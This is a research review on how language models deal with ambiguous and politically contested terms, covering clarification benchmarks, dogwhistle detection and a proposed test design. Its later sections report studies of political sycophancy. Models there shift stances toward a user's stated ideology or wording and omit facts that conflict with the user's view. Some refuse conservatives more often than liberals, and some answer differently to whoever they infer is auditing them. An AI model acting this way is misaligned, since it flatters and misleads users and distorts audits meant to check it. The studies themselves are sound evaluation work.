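| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

With ambiguous and clear questions weighted equally, the best model classified 62% correctly without passages and 67% with them, while chance would give 50%. GPT-4o misclassified about two-thirds of the questions rewritten to have only one meaning as ambiguous. These models didn't act on their judgements, which may be for the best, since a chatbot that asked for clarification whenever GPT-4.1 labelled a question ambiguous would do so for about half of all clear questions.

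Like Zhang and colleagues, Su and Cardie suspect that training on people's ratings discourages models from asking, but they don't test this. They could do so by comparing a model before and after training on ratings, or by training two copies with different rewards. The models were also instructed to answer the questions directly, which is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap.

The sorting of the answers has weaknesses too. It had no category for an answer that covers several readings, so a model that named three actresses who played Annie would count as answering directly. The model that did the sorting was also inconsistent. It found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions, a clarifying question in 0.3% and a refusal in none, yet it labelled only 91.7% as answers with neither a question nor a refusal. An error of that size makes differences of a few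 points between models hard to interpret.

### Results for newer models

These ten models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also tend to answer first rather than ask. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,142 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. They ran a separate conversation for each of the questions' 3,649 readings, with a simulated user who had that reading in mind. The model could answer or ask, and the user corrected any wrong assumption. The model was not told that the question was ambiguous.

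GPT-5.4 completed 32% of the conversations without making a wrong assumption or asking a repeated or irrelevant question, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31%. A model could do about as well by choosing one reading of each question and never asking, which would succeed in 1,142 of the 3,649 conversations (31%).

When Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask about any ambiguity it noticed, its wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But conversations grew from an average of 1.9 turns to 4.2, repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation, and only 25% of conversations were free of all three faults. Sometimes the model asked users to confirm what it had already understood, or kept asking about finer details of a point they had already settled. Telling a model to ask when unsure is therefore not enough, but better instructions help. A longer prompt, written after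 a review of 600 earlier conversations, raised the fault-free share to 39%.

Asking also doesn't help if the model can't use the reply. In *FinInteract* (2026), a test of ambiguous financial questions, asking made GPT-5 and Gemini more accurate, but the other ten models did no better or got worse. GPT-4o was one of those ten, even though its questions concerned the right kind of ambiguity 94% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5. Models can also find ambiguity that isn't there. According to *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a model that gives different answers to the same question because it doesn't know the facts may invent a second reading to explain the difference.

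*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) tested models that search before answering, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They often noticed factual errors in the user's question more easily than unclear names or missing criteria, probably because search results contradict the errors. A contested term is more like a missing criterion. If a user asks whether Denmark is socialist, a model will find some web pages that call it socialist and others that deny it, but none that identify the question as unclear.

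Programming assistants also make assumptions about what technical terms mean. *ClarEval* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that is asked to "clean up" some data and assumes this means deleting every row with a missing value. Silent assumptions like this were the most common failure when the assistant had only one turn.

### How the user's replies affect asking

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, divide ambiguity into five types:

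- Linguistic ambiguity comes from the wording, as in a request to hear about "the seal".
- Intent ambiguity is uncertainty about the task, as in "Help me write a report".
- Contextual ambiguity comes from an unspecified person, place or time.
- Epistemic ambiguity arises when the user relies on knowledge or standards that the model may not share, as in "Recommend a good movie".
- Interactional ambiguity comes from the user's replies, which may be vague or contradictory.

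"Socialist" fits the linguistic type because it has several senses, and often the epistemic type too, because people apply it by different standards. But this taxonomy has no type for words that mean different things to different communities.

Luo and colleagues collected 1,020 ambiguous requests and continued each with six types of simulated user, making 6,120 conversations. At each turn, ten models had to decide whether to ask or answer. This table shows how often four of them made the right choice, in per cent, for each type of user:

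| User's reply | Right choice | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Answer | 69 | 49 | 37 | 97 |
| Vague | Ask again | 82 | 96 | 95 | 37 |
| Off-topic | Ask again | 89 | 95 | 96 | 60 |
| Contradictory | Ask again | 82 | 97 | 92 | 42 |
| Factually wrong | Ask again | 70 | 84 | 94 | 39 |
| Refusal | Answer | 41 | 15 | 36 | 73 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask too few clarifying questions, especially later in a conversation. That is true of Qwen, but Gemini and Claude asked too many. They often asked again after a precise reply, and even more often after the user refused to clarify. A user who doesn't want to define "socialist" would find this irritating, and the model would do better to answer for each common meaning of the word.

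Both studies tested GPT-4.1. In Luo and colleagues' conversations, it asked for clarification 78% of the time on the first turn, when every request was still ambiguous. When Su and Cardie had it answer ambiguous questions, it asked 0.3% of the time. The studies used different questions, but much of the gap is probably because Luo and colleagues gave the model an explicit choice between asking and answering. Users seldom give a chatbot that choice, but its developer could do so in the instructions placed before the conversation.

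When a request depended on an undefined value word such as "good", each of the ten models asked for clarification at least 59% of the time on the first turn, which is somewhat encouraging for contested terms.

### Ambiguity relative to a model

A model may fail to ask for clarification because it knows only one of the possible answers. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the newer film may answer "Scarlett Johansson" without asking which film the user means.

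They therefore distinguish world ambiguity from model ambiguity. The world ambiguity of a question is the number of answers that are correct under some reading of it. Its model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a particular model has a real chance of giving. The snake question has a world ambiguity of 2 for every model, but its model ambiguity is 2 if the model has learned about both films and 1 if it has learned about only one.

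To estimate *M*(*x*), Tang and colleagues use clarifications, which are rewrites of the question that settle its meaning. A clarification must have exactly one correct answer, and that answer must also be correct for the original question under some reading. Two clarifications with the same answer count as equivalent. Each answer then corresponds to one group of equivalent clarifications, so a search for readings can start from answers. The procedure has four steps:

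1. Ask the model six times to list every plausible answer to the question, and pool the lists.
2. For each answer, have the model rewrite the question so that only this answer is correct, without giving the answer away.
3. Have the model answer each rewritten question ten times.
4. Keep an answer if it is the most common reply to its own question and appears at least six times.

Suppose the model lists Holloway, Johansson and Bill Murray, who voiced the bear in the 2016 film. It can write a question about the snake in one film whose answer is Holloway, and one about the snake in the other film whose answer is Johansson, but it should struggle to write one whose answer is Murray. Dropping Murray leaves two answers, so the model should ask which film the user means. If only one were left, the model should give it, and if none were left, it should decline to answer.

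Tang and colleagues tested the procedure on four models. They scored the recovered answers from 0 to 100, taking off points for both missing and extra answers. On 100 carefully checked questions, GPT-5.4 mini scored 74 with the procedure and 59 when it listed the possible answers once. The stronger GPT-5.5 scored 69 with the procedure, 68 with the single list, and 78 with an older method they had adapted. The extra steps may therefore become less useful as models improve.

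Some of AmbigQA's labels are wrong, so the questions had to be checked. For example, annotators marked "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?" as ambiguous because someone might want to know about the first woman to do it, but the question doesn't mention women. Some of the mistakes Su and Cardie counted may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

The procedure doesn't transfer easily to "Is Denmark socialist?", because the only short answers are "yes" and "no". The answer to "Does Denmark have a large welfare state?" is "yes", but so is the answer to "Is Denmark in Europe?", which has nothing to do with socialism. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows unrelated clarifications, but say that this doesn't happen in practice. An unrelated question is more likely to produce a matching answer when that answer is "yes" or "no" than when it is a name. A version for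 contested terms would have to compare the senses themselves as well as the answers.

Model ambiguity is also the wrong target if the aim is to protect the user. A model that has learned only the state-ownership sense of "socialist" would detect no ambiguity and answer "no", which would mislead anyone who means the welfare state. A developer could use surveys to find which senses people use, test which of them the model can produce, and train it on the missing ones.

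### Choosing the right sense

AmbigQA's ambiguities mostly concern dates, names, versions and places. Its closest question to the Denmark one is perhaps "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?" The answer depends on whether the user means the botanical or the culinary sense, but using either sense doesn't imply a political position. A model could handle thousands of questions like these and still fail to detect that "equality" has more than one sense.

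Models are very good at choosing a word's sense from a list. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on matching words in context to senses in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. The best model was right 95.6% of the time. On the hardest words, three professional lexicographers often disagreed (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement). Merging similar senses made both people and models more consistent. But these are dictionary senses, and the test doesn't check whether a model can tell which community's sense a speaker is using.

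One relevant test uses dogwhistles, terms with a hidden sense that only insiders recognize. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dogwhistle. When the models were given a few examples, Google's Gemini did best. It judged correctly whether a dogwhistle was present 87% of the time, compared with 67% for crowdworkers. Its accuracy fell to 76% when it also had to identify the dogwhistle and to 74% when it had to define it, compared with 49% and 47% for the crowdworkers.

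The researchers then gave models the hidden meaning of a word and asked which of about ten sentences used it that way. For example, "soy" usually refers to the bean, but can be an insult for men the speaker considers weak and liberal. GPT-4 did best at this easier task, and the researchers used the approach to collect 16,550 coded examples from Reddit and the US Congress.

Hidden senses that nobody has listed are much harder to discover. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) tested three existing methods for finding new dogwhistles, and all scored below 5 out of 100. A new method that used language models scored 2 to 20 points higher. In an example from *ToxiFrench* (2025), a French commenter wrote "no more expensive than teachers and Swedes". On some French forums, "Swedes" is a sarcastic term for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent, but GPT-4o mini explained the comment as a comparison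 of prices. A French reader who didn't know the code would probably have missed the meaning too.

Newer models still have trouble with this kind of language. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Riabi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the in-group language of two extremist platforms and found that general-purpose models could not decode it consistently. Specialized prompts and further training on such language helped considerably. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) gave three models a detailed account of the ways people disguise meaning and had them look for coded language in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Accuracy was higher than with the best existing account by 3.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 2.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

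Contested terms should be easier for models than dogwhistles in one way, because people use "socialist" openly in both senses and models have read plenty of examples of each. The difficulty is telling which sense a particular user means. Dogwhistle tests provide little evidence of whether models can do this, because annotators usually decide the correct answer without asking the writer. That is reasonable when the writer would deny the hidden meaning, but someone who asks whether Denmark is socialist has no reason to hide what they mean, so a tester can ask them.

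### What a direct test would need

No benchmark seems to test contested terms directly. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) still lists the shifting meanings of political terms among the field's core research problems.

A test would first need a list of contested terms, which could come from the Bridging Dictionary, an AI-generated guide to 796 political terms that Republicans and Democrats use differently on social media. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) describes its entry for "terrorists", a word Fox News uses mostly about Islamic extremists and foreign threats, and MSNBC mostly about domestic right-wing violence. But the two outlets may differ in emphasis rather than meaning, so testers should keep only terms that communities apply differently to the same described cases, such as the four invented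 countries in the test for "socialist".

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to score ambiguity in rules and policies that could also work for single words. Each person judges whether a rule permits a case, and the answer is scored as 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for undecided. If the average answer is *m*, disagreement on that case is 4*m*(1 − *m*), which is 0 when everyone answers yes or everyone answers no, and 1 when *m* is 0.5.

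Suppose one person says an invented country is socialist and another says it isn't. The average answer is 0.5, so the disagreement score is 1. The score would also be 1 if both were undecided. Dong and colleagues separate these cases by calculating how much of the score comes from individual indecision and how much from differences between people. Here, the score comes entirely from differences in the first case and entirely from indecision in the second. Indecision suggests that a term is vague, while differences between people suggest that it could be contested, provided that the answers differ by community.

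Testers shouldn't just ask a model which terms are contested. When Dong and colleagues had a model rate ambiguity directly, it failed on a set of examples, some of which were rules that sounded decisive but that people disagreed about.

The next step is to recruit users from different communities, such as American Democrats, American Republicans and Australians. Each would chat with the model about a related subject in their own words and then ask the same question, word for word, such as "Is Denmark a socialist country?" or "Do liberals favour tax cuts?" Any consistent difference in the model's answers between communities would have to come from the earlier conversation. *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues, uses a similar control, putting dogwhistles and openly toxic terms into identical prompts.

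Users should confirm which sense of a term they meant before they see the model's reply, because the reply might influence them. If the term is "socialist", for example, they could say which of several described countries qualify. They should also be able to say that they had no particular sense in mind.

The test should score three things separately. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2025), in *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities*, already do something like this for questions about supply chains, with separate scores for noticing the ambiguity, asking good questions and arriving at what the user meant. For contested terms, the scores could be:

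- Detection: how much more often the model notices several senses in contested terms than in ordinary ones such as "Democrats". A model that calls everything ambiguous would score zero.
- Choice of sense: how often the model's best guess matches the sense the user confirmed. If 60 of 100 users mean the welfare state, a model that always assumes this will be right 60% of the time, so only a higher score shows that it is using the context.
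- Response: whether the user ends up with an accurate picture. After the conversation, users could answer factual questions, such as whether the Danish state owns most of the country's companies. This doesn't favour any of the four approaches.

The response score should also take the user's time into account. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a conversation 1 point if the model identifies what the user meant and 0 if it doesn't, then subtract points for the length of the model's messages and for unhelpful questions. The same deductions would work here.

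A single overall score would hide what a model needs to improve. Two models could each leave 70 of 100 users with an accurate picture of Denmark, but fail the other 30 for different reasons. One might never notice that "socialist" has two senses and always assume the one that 70 of the users mean. The other might ask every user which sense they mean, then misuse 30 of the replies. The second model already notices the ambiguity, so training it to do so would not raise its score.

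## Does following the user's wording slant the answer?

A user's wording can help a model work out what they mean by "socialist", but it can also reveal their politics. Supporters of sense inference say that a model that adapts to such cues is understanding the user, while critics say it is flattering them. Either can be right, depending on whether the cues change how the model interprets the word or what it recommends. If a user who means a large welfare state asks whether Denmark is socialist, a model that answers yes has understood the question. If the same user asks whether the United States should copy Denmark, and the model says yes only because they seem left-wing, it is flattering them.

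*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ideological mimicry" for a shift in a model's political stance towards the position signalled by the user's wording, assumptions or stated identity. Other researchers call this political sycophancy, where sycophancy means a model's tendency to agree with its user.

### Two labels for one question

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested ten models on ten disputed topics, including abortion, climate policy and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. The study covered the United States, Britain and Australia, but some topics applied to only one or two of these countries, which left 23 combinations of topic and country. The researchers registered their predictions and main analysis before collecting data. Their dataset, POLI-SHIFT, uses questions from national election surveys as a baseline, then separately varies the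 political labels in a question, its premises and a short biography of the user.

The researchers tested labels with pairs of questions that differ only in their loaded terms. One pair is about whether Britain should provide military assistance. In the first version, the help goes to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". In the second, it goes to "the Kiev regime" in response to "Russia's special military operation".

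Models answered in two formats. In multiple choice, they picked one of five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In free text, they wrote up to 50 words, and three of the ten models scored every answer, including their own, from 1 to 5. The scoring models weren't told which model had written an answer or which version of the question it had answered. The final score was the median of the three. On both scales, 5 means the strongest support for the side that the researchers designated "pro", such as helping Ukraine. If a model's answers score 4 with the pro-side wording and 3 with the anti-side wording, the gap is 1 point. The largest possible gap is 4.

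Changing the labels produced an average gap of 0.74 points, and changing the premises produced one of 1.14. This table breaks the averages down by format and model type. Open-weight models are ones anyone can download and run.

| What changed | Models | Multiple choice | Free text | Both formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Seven open-weight | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Labels | Three closed | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
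| Labels | All ten | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Premises | Seven open-weight | 0.76 | 1.68 | 1.22 |
| Premises | Three closed | 0.66 | 1.22 | 0.94 |
| Premises | All ten | 0.73 | 1.55 | 1.14 |

A gap of this size could just mean that a model went from "strongly agree" to "agree", so the researchers also counted reversals, where the two labels put a model on opposite sides of the midpoint. Open-weight models reversed on 16.9% of pairs and closed ones on 4.2%. Reversals were much more common in multiple choice (24.0% for open-weight models and 7.3% for closed ones) than in free text (9.8% and 1.2%). People usually ask chatbots open questions and get prose answers, so the free-text figures are probably the better guide to ordinary use.

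The closed models differ widely, so the 4.2% average describes none of them well. GPT-6 Luna reversed on 20.9% of the multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed on at most 0.9%. A closed model can therefore reverse as often as a typical open-weight one, or almost never. None of the three is its developer's strongest model, and the researchers ran them with reasoning switched off, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

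The free-text reversal rate also depends on which model scores the answers. For the open-weight models, it was 7.8% with one of the three scoring models and 20.5% with another. But however the answers were scored, no more than 1% of free-text pairs reversed in the direction opposite to the researchers' prediction. Random variation would have produced reversals in both directions, so the labels seem to have caused the reversals.

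Labels made the most difference on Gaza, with a gap of 1.10 points, and the least on immigration, with 0.28. This is a little surprising, because "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants" are the most commonly cited example of loaded language. Perhaps developers have trained models to be careful with this pair, or perhaps immigration labels contain fewer factual claims than a phrase like "unprovoked invasion".

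### Loaded premises

Premises produced the larger gap, but they are weaker evidence of mimicry. In the multiple-choice format, one statement about American immigration was that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and another was that immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers. Someone could consistently accept both claims. Open-weight models leaned towards agreeing with both sides' statements in about a fifth of the topic-country combinations, and those cases made up 38% of their multiple-choice gap.

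The free-text questions assumed the claim they asked about, for example by asking how immigration depresses wages. A model that explains how will sound opposed to immigration, whatever stance it would take on immigration policy. It would do better to say first whether immigration depresses wages, because otherwise it may leave the user with a false belief. But accepting a premise to answer a question is a different fault from adopting the user's politics.

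### Whether both labels ask the same thing

The matched labels have a milder version of this problem. "Unprovoked" implies something about how the war began, and a person who believes an invasion was unprovoked has more reason to help the country under attack. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues registered the study, they assumed they could change the labels while keeping the meaning constant. In the finished paper, they grant that the labels may carry different presuppositions (things a question takes for granted), and they claim only that models are sensitive to politically loaded wording. Some of the change in the models' answers could therefore be a correct response to a different question.

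POLI-SHIFT words one question with two different labels. If both wordings mean the same thing, the model's answers should ideally be the same. "Is Denmark socialist?" is a different case, because two users can use the same word to ask different questions. When they mean different things by "socialist", a model should give them different answers. If it told both of them "no", it would score perfectly for consistency but mislead one of them.

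Researchers could separate comprehension from mimicry by defining the terms explicitly. They would add the same sentences to both versions of the Ukraine question, explaining that the terms refer to the government in Kyiv and to Russia's entry into Ukraine in February 2022, and that the question assumes nothing about whether Russia had been provoked. They would then check whether the gap closes. They would also need a version with an irrelevant addition of the same length, because any extra text might make a model more careful. The table shows what different explanations predict. The average gap for labels comes from POLI-SHIFT, and the other numbers are invented.

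| Explanation | Original pair | Irrelevant addition | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels ask different questions | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| The model follows the politics of the wording | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Half of each | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Extra text makes the model careful | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Even if the gap closed, that would not quite settle the matter, because a user who supplies such an even-handed definition no longer sounds partisan. The definition might remove the political signal along with the difference in meaning. To check, researchers could word the question neutrally and put the loaded label in an earlier remark, such as a request to correct the spelling of a paragraph about "the Kiev regime". The question would then be identical for everyone, so if the answers still differed, the model would be responding to what the label suggests about the user.

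The same control works for a word with two senses. Suppose one user writes like a democratic socialist and another like a free-market conservative, and both ask whether Denmark is socialist. If neither defines the word, a model might reasonably answer them differently. If both say they mean state ownership of industry, the answers should match, as they should if both say they mean a large welfare state. The second definition needs a threshold, such as social spending above a fifth of national income, because otherwise the model could please each user by being strict or generous about "large". In every case, the model should tell both users the same things about Danish taxes and companies.

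Macmillan-Scott and colleagues didn't run this control, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 0.74 points is mimicry. But models also shift their answers when the question stays the same and only the user changes, and differences in meaning can hardly explain that.

### When only the user changes

The third part of POLI-SHIFT put a one- or two-sentence biography before each survey question. The biographies covered 2,700 combinations of ideology, race, gender, age and education, such as a liberal Black man in his 40s who finished secondary school. Eight of the ten models gave enough usable answers to analyse.

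Stated ideology affected the answers far more than any other factor. The gap between answers to liberals and answers to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. After allowing for the other factors, ideology accounted for between 10% and 37% of the remaining variation in a model's answers, while race, gender, age and education each accounted for less than 2%. These small demographic effects are mildly reassuring about stereotyping, at least for survey questions, though other researchers have found larger effects of race when models make recommendations.

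The biographies also affected whether users got an answer at all. Claude Haiku 5.5 at first refused 26% of questions from conservatives and 16% of those from liberals, and Llama 4 Scout refused 13% and 3%. A comparison of stances doesn't show this difference because it excludes refusals.

This part of the study is open to some doubt because the prompt gives no reason for including the user's biography. A model could interpret "I am conservative. Do you favor or oppose...?" as a request to predict what a conservative would say. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) avoided most of that ambiguity by having the asker state a political identity and request the model's own view. They put survey questions to six models from 2025 or earlier and compared the answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans.

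On 500 questions that divide the parties, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' 70% to 77% of the time when the asker gave no identity. This fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model, when the asker was a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker was a progressive Democrat. It was almost the same for a university researcher as for an asker who gave no identity. By a more detailed measure, which compares the spread of answers with each party's, the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one.

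Törnberg and Schimmel think the leftward shift was small because models already assume that whoever gives them a political questionnaire is on the left. They asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker's identity wasn't stated, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% when the asker was described as a progressive Democrat and 19% when described as a conservative Republican. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, tests of political bias partly measure how models treat the tester. But a model that leans left might also expect other people to agree with it, as people often do.

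POLI-SHIFT doesn't show the same imbalance. In six of its eight models, a liberal biography moved answers further from those given to an ideologically neutral user than a conservative biography did. It used different questions, models and countries, so it doesn't refute Törnberg and Schimmel, but the eightfold difference probably doesn't hold for language models in general.

### Declared ideology in Brazil

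The pattern also appears in Portuguese. Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, tested 21 models on 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. In the instructions, they described the user as left-wing, as right-wing, or not at all. Across 47,376 responses, all the models moved towards the user's side, and most went from leaning left to leaning right when the user was right-wing. The shifts were largest on the economy and security, and smallest on corruption and democratic institutions.

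Soares and colleagues placed each model on a left–right scale by comparing how strongly it agreed with the two statements in each pair, then ranked the models by how far they moved. A model that agrees with everything stays near the middle whoever is asking, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model holds a steady position. Llama 3.1 8B moved the least of the 21 models, but it also agreed with more than 90% of statements under all three conditions, so its low score may only reflect a tendency to agree.

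Models could reply only with one of five options, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. This makes the results easy to compare but can't show what a longer answer would have left out. La Banca's *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (2026), a news report on the study, describes the responses as omitting facts that conflict with the user's view, which this format couldn't measure. It also quotes Zanoni Dias, one of the researchers, as saying that it is hard to distinguish pleasing the user from giving a correct answer, and as advising users to ask for arguments on both sides.

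### Labels and stated opinions

Longer answers do seem to leave more out when the prompt includes the user's political group or opinion. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 13 models comment on 450 short news items about policy, in up to 200 words. The prompts gave the user's political group, the user's opinion, both or neither. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13, judged that 9% of answers omitted one side's facts or arguments when the prompt gave neither, 20% when it gave the group, 28% when it gave the opinion and 39% when it gave both.

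The models whose answers shifted most in response to a group label tended to shift least in response to an opinion, with a correlation of −0.76. Kimi K2.5 moved away from stated opinions, leaning left when the user argued for the right. A test that uses only opinions would therefore miss much of the shift in some models' answers. Answers that followed a group label also contained fewer obvious signs of bias, so users who mention their politics but not their view of the issue may find the slant harder to notice.

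Sometimes a group label outweighed what the user had said. When the prompt described a user as a committed conservative but the user argued for a left-wing position, the answers from Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B both moved to the right, by almost 7 points on a scale from −10 to 10. If a conservative says that by "socialist" they mean a large welfare state, a model with the same tendency might still use the meaning it associates with conservatives.

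The sizes of these shifts are uncertain, because the models that scored the answers agreed less often when a prompt contained both a group and an opinion. The instructions also told each model that it was writing an analysis for a user with the given background, which could sound like a request to tailor the analysis. Fu and colleagues tested their models only on American politics.

### The language of the question

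A user can also signal a side by writing in their own language. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues. Seven of these were disputes between countries with different languages, so they translated those questions into both languages. Models tended to favour the side whose language the question was in. Among the seven models that could answer the translated questions, stances reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o mini, for example, supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

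Alali and colleagues suggest that a question in Turkish makes a model rely more on Turkish texts, which mostly take Turkey's side. This could happen even if the model had no tendency to please its users. The same explanation might apply to labels. People who write "the Kiev regime" mostly oppose helping Ukraine, and a model that has learned from their writing may repeat their views when a user writes the phrase. If so, training models not to flatter would remove only part of the problem. POLI-SHIFT can't identify the cause either, because it compares finished models rather than versions of one model from different stages of training.

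Translation may account for some of the reversals. Alali and colleagues used machine translation, which can slightly change the meaning of a question, and political terms often have no exact equivalent. An explicit definition in both languages would help here too. Alali and colleagues also asked which side was "justified" and often gave the two countries as the options, which makes a model less likely to say that each side has a case.

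The language a user writes in is a poor guide to what they believe. Many people in Turkey disagree with their government, and a Greek student may write in Turkish to practise. But language is one of the best cues to what a user means by a word, so a model should use the Turkish meaning of a Turkish word. That is no reason to change its answer about who owns an island.

### What personalization does to people

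The studies of mimicry measure what models write, and none tests whether the models' answers change anyone's politics. The closest evidence comes from *Tailored to you*, a trial of relationship advice in which 992 people talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile based on a survey they had filled in.

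Personalization had little to do with most of the changes over the five days. People in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful, at about the same rate. In a test at the end, those with a personalized chatbot were no more likely to accept its impossible suggestions. After the first session, they were less inclined to take its advice than people whose chatbot knew nothing about them, though the difference later narrowed, at least for the group with survey profiles.

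People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations revealed more about themselves as the days went on. They and the group without personalization became less comfortable asking other humans for advice, while people whose chatbot had a survey profile of them did not. The researchers suggest that a chatbot with a ready-made profile seems more like a machine and so replaces friends less easily. This explanation is a guess, and the researchers measured so many outcomes that some differences could be due to chance.

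These results cast doubt on the assumption that a chatbot that knows its user must strongly influence them. *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment on political persuasion in which tailoring arguments to people's demographics or existing attitudes made only a small difference. But these findings don't rule out a slower effect from hearing mostly one's own side's version of events for years and rarely meeting a good objection. To detect that, researchers would have to track people's political beliefs for much longer, comparing people whose chatbot adapts its stance to them, people whose chatbot doesn't, and people who don't use a chatbot.
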